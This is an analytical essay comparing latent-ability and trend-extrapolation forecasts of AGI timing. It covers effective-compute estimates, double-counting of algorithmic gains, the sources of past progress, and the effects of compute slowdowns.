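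Reasoning models are the best recent example of such a fix. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated the compute-equivalent gain on maths and science tests from GPT-4o to o1, and between two versions of Claude. The central estimate was a tenfold gain, equivalent to a year of progress. Individual estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, equivalent to two years.

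The result also depends on how fast effective compute grows. Estimates of the yearly gain from better algorithms and data range from 1.57-fold, in a study of small models, to 60-fold. The highest comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at how quickly later models match an existing level of ability with less compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. If training compute also grows 4.5-fold a year, a 20-fold gain equals 18 months of growth on the lowest estimate, 9 on Epoch AI's and 6 on the highest. Because the formula uses logarithms, a nearly 40-fold difference between the estimates changes the answer only by a factor of three.

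METR's time horizons offer a rough check on Aschenbrenner's estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that ten times more effective compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. If that relationship holds, the old doubling time of seven months implies that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year, which is close to Aschenbrenner's figure. A doubling time of four months implies growth of nearly 100-fold a year. At that rate, a 20-fold gain in effective compute would equal only about 8 months of growth, and a 5-fold gain about 4 months. The relationship may have changed since developers began to rely on reinforcement learning, but Aschenbrenner's figure probably overstates how much time a fix saves today.

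### A head start or a faster pace

A one-off gain moves the date without changing the rate of progress afterwards. How much this matters depends on the remaining gap, meaning how many times more effective compute AI would need to do the job without the fix. The table compares a gain of 20 with a lasting doubling of the pace, starting from growth of tenfold a year:

| Remaining gap | Wait on the existing trend | Wait after a one-off gain of 20 | Wait if the pace doubles |
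|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 24 months | 8 months | 12 months |
| 10,000-fold | 48 months | 32 months | 24 months |
| 1 billion-fold | 9 years | 7 years 8 months | 4½ years |

The gain saves about 16 months in every row. It makes AGI imminent only in the first row, where AGI was already two years away. When the gap is more than 400-fold (20 × 20), doubling the pace saves more time than the gain does.

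Nobody knows how much latent capability current models have, but the relationship between compute and time horizons gives a rough idea of how much it would matter. Starting from a time horizon of 40 hours, AI would need about 23 times more effective compute to reach tasks that take a working month, and about 5,500 times more to reach tasks that take a working year. If month-long tasks are enough to replace a researcher, a 20-fold gain would nearly suffice. If the threshold is a working year, the same gain covers about a third of the distance on a logarithmic scale. Two people who agree on how much latent capability current models have could therefore still disagree about whether AGI is close.

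### When one fix does more

The formula treats every fix as equivalent to some amount of compute, so it could badly understate the effect of a fix that removes the only obstacle to a whole class of work. Suppose that, on current trends, AI will be good enough at coding in 2027, at judgement in 2029 and at remembering what it learns on the job in 2031. If a researcher needs all three, AI can't do the job until 2031. Solving memory now would bring that date forward by two years, even if it hardly changed AI's average benchmark score. Many other jobs for which memory was the only obstacle would become possible at once.

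In this example, though, the date can't move earlier than 2029, because judgement then becomes the obstacle. A forecaster who argues that one fix will bring AGI almost immediately has to show that it removes the last obstacle. The agents of late 2025 suddenly became useful because they were now reliable enough for programming, but they still weren't good enough at the rest of a researcher's job.

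A fix can also change the rate of progress, and reasoning models may have done so. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. A one-off gain would have produced a jump followed by a return to 8 points a year. Two years at the faster rate add 14 points to the old trend, equal to 21 months of progress at the old rate. That is more than the one year the formula gives for the first reasoning models.

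Reasoning may have had this larger effect because developers, once they knew how to train a model to reason, could keep scaling up reinforcement learning and thinking time. The dates don't match perfectly, since the speed-up seems to have begun five months before OpenAI released o1, but the estimated starting date is uncertain. The speed-up is the best evidence that removing one limit can do more than produce a one-time gain.

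Claude Mythos Preview is an example of how hard it is to tell a one-time jump from a lasting increase in the rate of progress. On Anthropic's version of the index, the model represented about six months of progress in three months. Wiblin noted in July 2026 that progress seemed to return to its earlier rate over the next two months, even though Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their research, but two months of data were too little to settle the question. He thought the jump probably came from an unusually large pre-training run, with a model rumoured to be five times the size of its predecessor. METR later used more models and estimated that the rate of progress at Anthropic had doubled. That favours a lasting change, though the range of METR's estimate is wide.

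A fix could have an even larger effect if it let AI speed up research into the next fix. Estimates differ on whether such a feedback loop would keep accelerating or fade, according to Epoch AI's review of software progress. A researcher told Wiblin that some work that took a year during a PhD a decade ago would now take an afternoon, partly because of shared code. AI researchers' tools have therefore improved enormously, yet for most of that decade these improvements only kept progress roughly steady.

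That history is a reason for caution, but it isn't decisive, because people still had to do the thinking, even with better tools. The result might be different if AI replaced the people too. But a forecast that relies on this feedback loop needs evidence about research, and hidden ability in current models would not be enough.

### Counting the same gain twice

Suppose a forecaster extends METR's curve to tasks that take a working year, gets May 2028, and then subtracts 16 months to account for a 20-fold gain that has not yet been unlocked. The calculation that produces the new date, January 2027, makes two mistakes.

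The 16-month figure is based on effective compute growing tenfold a year, but METR's curve has been rising much faster than that. At the curve's pace, the gain is worth about seven months. A more serious problem is that the curve already includes past gains of this kind, because METR tests finished models in scaffolds. Extending the curve therefore means assuming that developers will keep finding such gains at about the same rate.

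The two methods overlap a lot. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that between GPT-2 and GPT-4, training compute grew about 10,000-fold and better algorithms contributed another factor of 80. Including post-training brings the total closer to ten million, which implies that post-training contributed a factor of about 12. Nearly all the post-training techniques behind this estimate date from 2022 and 2023. If they arrived evenly over those two years, they added about 3.5-fold a year, slightly more than the threefold a year assumed for algorithms. Any curve fitted to finished models since 2022 therefore includes large gains from unhobbling.

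A forecaster can add latent gains to a trend that doesn't already include them, such as Aschenbrenner's count of effective compute. Epoch AI's estimate of tenfold software progress already includes post-training, so adding gains from post-training to it would count them twice.

A forecaster can also legitimately adjust a trend in finished models. If testers gave every model too few tokens, the forecaster can raise the whole curve by the amount that a larger allowance would add. This changes the starting point but not necessarily the slope. A forecaster who expects fixes to arrive faster than before can make the slope steeper, but should explain why the pace will change. A list of remaining flaws isn't enough to justify a steeper slope, since developers have had such a list throughout the period the curve covers.

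The gains attributed to compute and algorithms can also overlap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed. When it buys more chips, trouble connecting them lowers that figure to 40%, and its engineers then bring it back to 60%. Recording the engineers' work as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain would count it twice if the forecast already assumes that the new chips run at 60%.

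Even gains from separate techniques may not multiply when the techniques are combined. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured a series of improvements to small language models one at a time. Multiplying the results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the improvements together produced only a 7.9-fold one. At tenfold growth a year, the predicted gain equals 16 months of progress and the measured gain equals 11. These improvements were changes to pre-training, so prompts and scaffolds may combine better or worse, but a forecaster shouldn't just multiply the best published figure for each technique.

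### Where the progress came from

Separating the sources of past progress would show which can continue. Ho and colleagues attributed slightly more than half of the improvement in the best models to software and the rest to training compute. Other recent studies divide the software share further.

Gundlach and Fogelson's team concluded that two changes produced 88% of the gain in pre-training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Developers replaced the LSTM, an older type of network, with the transformer, and later corrected the balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both changes help more as training runs get larger. In the team's experiments, the transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. Some apparent progress in algorithms therefore came from an old idea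 becoming more useful as compute increased.

The experiments used models with fewer than 30 million weights, so the team had to extrapolate a long way to reach the scale of 2023 models. If the result holds, a compute slowdown would reduce the gains from algorithms too. New fixes would also be harder to recognise, because an idea that looks modest in a small experiment might be very valuable in a large one.

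Better data may have contributed more to pretraining progress than better algorithms. For the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han trained small models using each year's typical design and public text collection from 2019 to 2025. Better data had the same effect as 12 times more compute, and better model designs had the same effect as 3.7 times more. The comparison probably undervalues design because it used small models, while many innovations mainly made very large training runs possible. Data quality may also matter less for large models, which have room to learn from poorer text.

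This is a problem for both methods. Better training text teaches a model more, so the gains from it aren't evidence that the model already had the ability. Most of the text collections in the experiment were selected from the same scrape of the web, and developers can't keep improving that selection forever. A trend forecaster has to assume that other sources, such as text written by AI, will take over as this one runs out.

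Epoch AI divided reasoning models' tenfold gain about evenly between the extra training and the longer thinking. On a logarithmic scale, each was worth a factor of about 3, or six months at Aschenbrenner's rate. Ord's *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference* gives training a smaller direct role. On a set of hard school maths problems, the training added only 6 percentage points when the model used the same number of tokens as before. But it taught the model to make good use of reasoning up to 30 times as long. The base model couldn't have used most of that extra reasoning, so letting it think longer without the training would not have produced the full gain.

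Longer thinking can't keep driving progress if it makes AI ever more expensive relative to people. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that most of 2025's progress didn't depend on such a rise in relative cost. Redwood later found that AI's cost stayed near 3% of a person's, which supports both that view and the trend forecasts.

No public study divides the progress of 2026 in this way. Developers don't publish how much compute they use for post-training, and Patel and Han acknowledge that many of the gains of the past two years came from reinforcement learning, which their experiment left out. We therefore can't say how much of the recent trend came from drawing out existing ability.

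### How each forecast would change

The two methods respond differently to the same news:

| What happens | Forecast from latent ability | Forecast from trends |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in compute halves | Ability that models already have is unaffected, and a gain of 20 is worth 31 months instead of 16 | Time horizons grow about half as fast |
| Reinforcement learning doesn't spill over to messy work | The date moves later unless developers can train judgement directly | The dates for software tasks hold, but they say less about the whole job |
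| A new training method appears | The date moves much earlier if the method removes the last obstacle, and otherwise only a little | The date stays the same if the method is about as good as past ones, and moves earlier if progress speeds up |

The effect of a compute slowdown depends mostly on when it starts. If compute growth had halved in September 2026, the trend forecast for year-long tasks would move from May 2028 to early 2030. A slowdown that starts in 2030 would delay only harder thresholds. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects an 80% success rate on month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend does. Progress has since been faster than that 2025 trend, so the seven-year figure is out of date.

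The forecast assumes that compute is the main limit on new algorithms. Accounting for human researchers' contribution changes the result little, since halving compute growth still slows the growth of time horizons by about 45%. The result could change much more if AI took over the research, a possibility the forecast excludes by design.

Aschenbrenner's forecast also depends more on compute than the table suggests, because his 2027 date relies on larger training runs. He calls unhobblings "likely finite" and expects gains from spending, chips and algorithms all to slow after the early 2030s.

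Weak spillover would most undermine forecasts of a complete AI researcher. Epoch AI's finding that reasoning models did better than their predecessors on about 90% of the benchmarks it examined is encouraging. But most benchmarks have answers that a program can check, and the gains were small or absent in creative writing and in guessing where a photograph was taken. A trend forecaster could correctly predict the length of software tasks AI can complete for years and still be wrong about when AI can choose good experiments.

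It would be easier to notice a new training method than to judge how much it matters. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a doubling of the rate of progress usually showed up in benchmark data within two or three months, though their test also raised many false alarms. A latent-ability forecaster could react sooner, for example on the day a developer announced a working form of continual learning. But the new method might, like earlier fixes, only seem to be the last one needed for AGI.
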